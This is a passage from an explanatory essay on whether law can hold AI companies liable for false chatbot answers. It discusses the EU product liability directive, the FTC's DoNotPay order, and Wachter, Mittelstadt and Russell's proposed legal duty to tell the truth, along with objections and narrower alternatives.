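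A chatbot that gives a wrong dose is software that produces information, so either side could argue that the rule supports them. The maker will compare the answer to the newspaper column. The patient can reply that the newspaper's paper and ink worked properly, but a chatbot is meant to answer questions, so one that gets doses wrong doesn't work. The patient's argument seems better, but the courts haven't had a chance to rule on it. The directive also covers only death, injury (including psychological harm that a doctor would recognise), damage to property and loss of private data, so it wouldn't cover Moffatt's fares or Wolf River's contracts.

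The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI answers. Its Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which usually means misleading promises about a product. In 2025, for example, the commission finalised an order against DoNotPay, a company that had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. The commission can also demand documents from a company before deciding whether to bring a case.

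### A legal duty to tell the truth

These laws all need a victim with a particular kind of loss.

| Result of a false answer | Law most likely to help |
|---|---|
| A traveller overpays for a flight | Negligent misrepresentation |
| A company loses customers over a false accusation | Defamation |
| A wrong dose injures a patient | Possibly the new EU directive |
| A million people learn the wrong year for a bridge | None of these |

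Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell of the University of Oxford focus mainly on the last row. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they use the term "careless speech" for plausible, confident answers that contain errors, misleading references or bias. They argue that these errors, though each may be trivial, will together degrade science, education and the facts that citizens of a democracy share. They find that European law imposes duties to tell the truth only in limited areas, and propose a general duty for companies that provide language models. They draw on the duties of scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians, and on a German ruling about Google's autocomplete that the Munich judges also discussed.

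An obvious objection is that somebody has to decide what is true. Deciding is easy for the bridge and much harder for the causes of a war, and neither a company nor a government looks like a safe judge. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to guide the choice. Such a process could reasonably settle which kinds of source a model should prefer and how it should present disagreements, but not whether a drug is safe, because a majority can be wrong about that.

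Free speech is another obstacle, especially in the United States, where the constitution protects many false statements. The Munich judges gave this little weight. According to Techdirt, they described an AI's opinion as "the result of an algorithm" rather than anyone's conviction, and saw the overviews mainly as a business activity. But readers also have an interest in free speech, because a company that fears penalties may stop its model from discussing anything controversial, including things that are true.

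The cost also depends on the penalty. A fine for false answers would work like the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose for tests. If a false answer costs a company 99 times as much as a true one earns, the company should let its model answer only when the chance of being right is above 99%. The model would then withhold many correct answers. A large company could pay for enough checking to keep answering, but a small one might have to close.

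A narrower duty would avoid much of this by requiring companies to take certain steps rather than guarantee the truth. They might have to publish error rates for subjects such as medicine, compare answers with the pages they cite, and correct falsehoods that people report. The Northwestern team similarly called for holding AI Overviews to Google's own standards for health information. A regulator could check whether a company had taken these steps without ruling on every disputed fact. The museum's chatbot might still give 1950 if it relied on a careless travel blog, but the museum would have to fix the answer once a pupil's parent reported the mistake.
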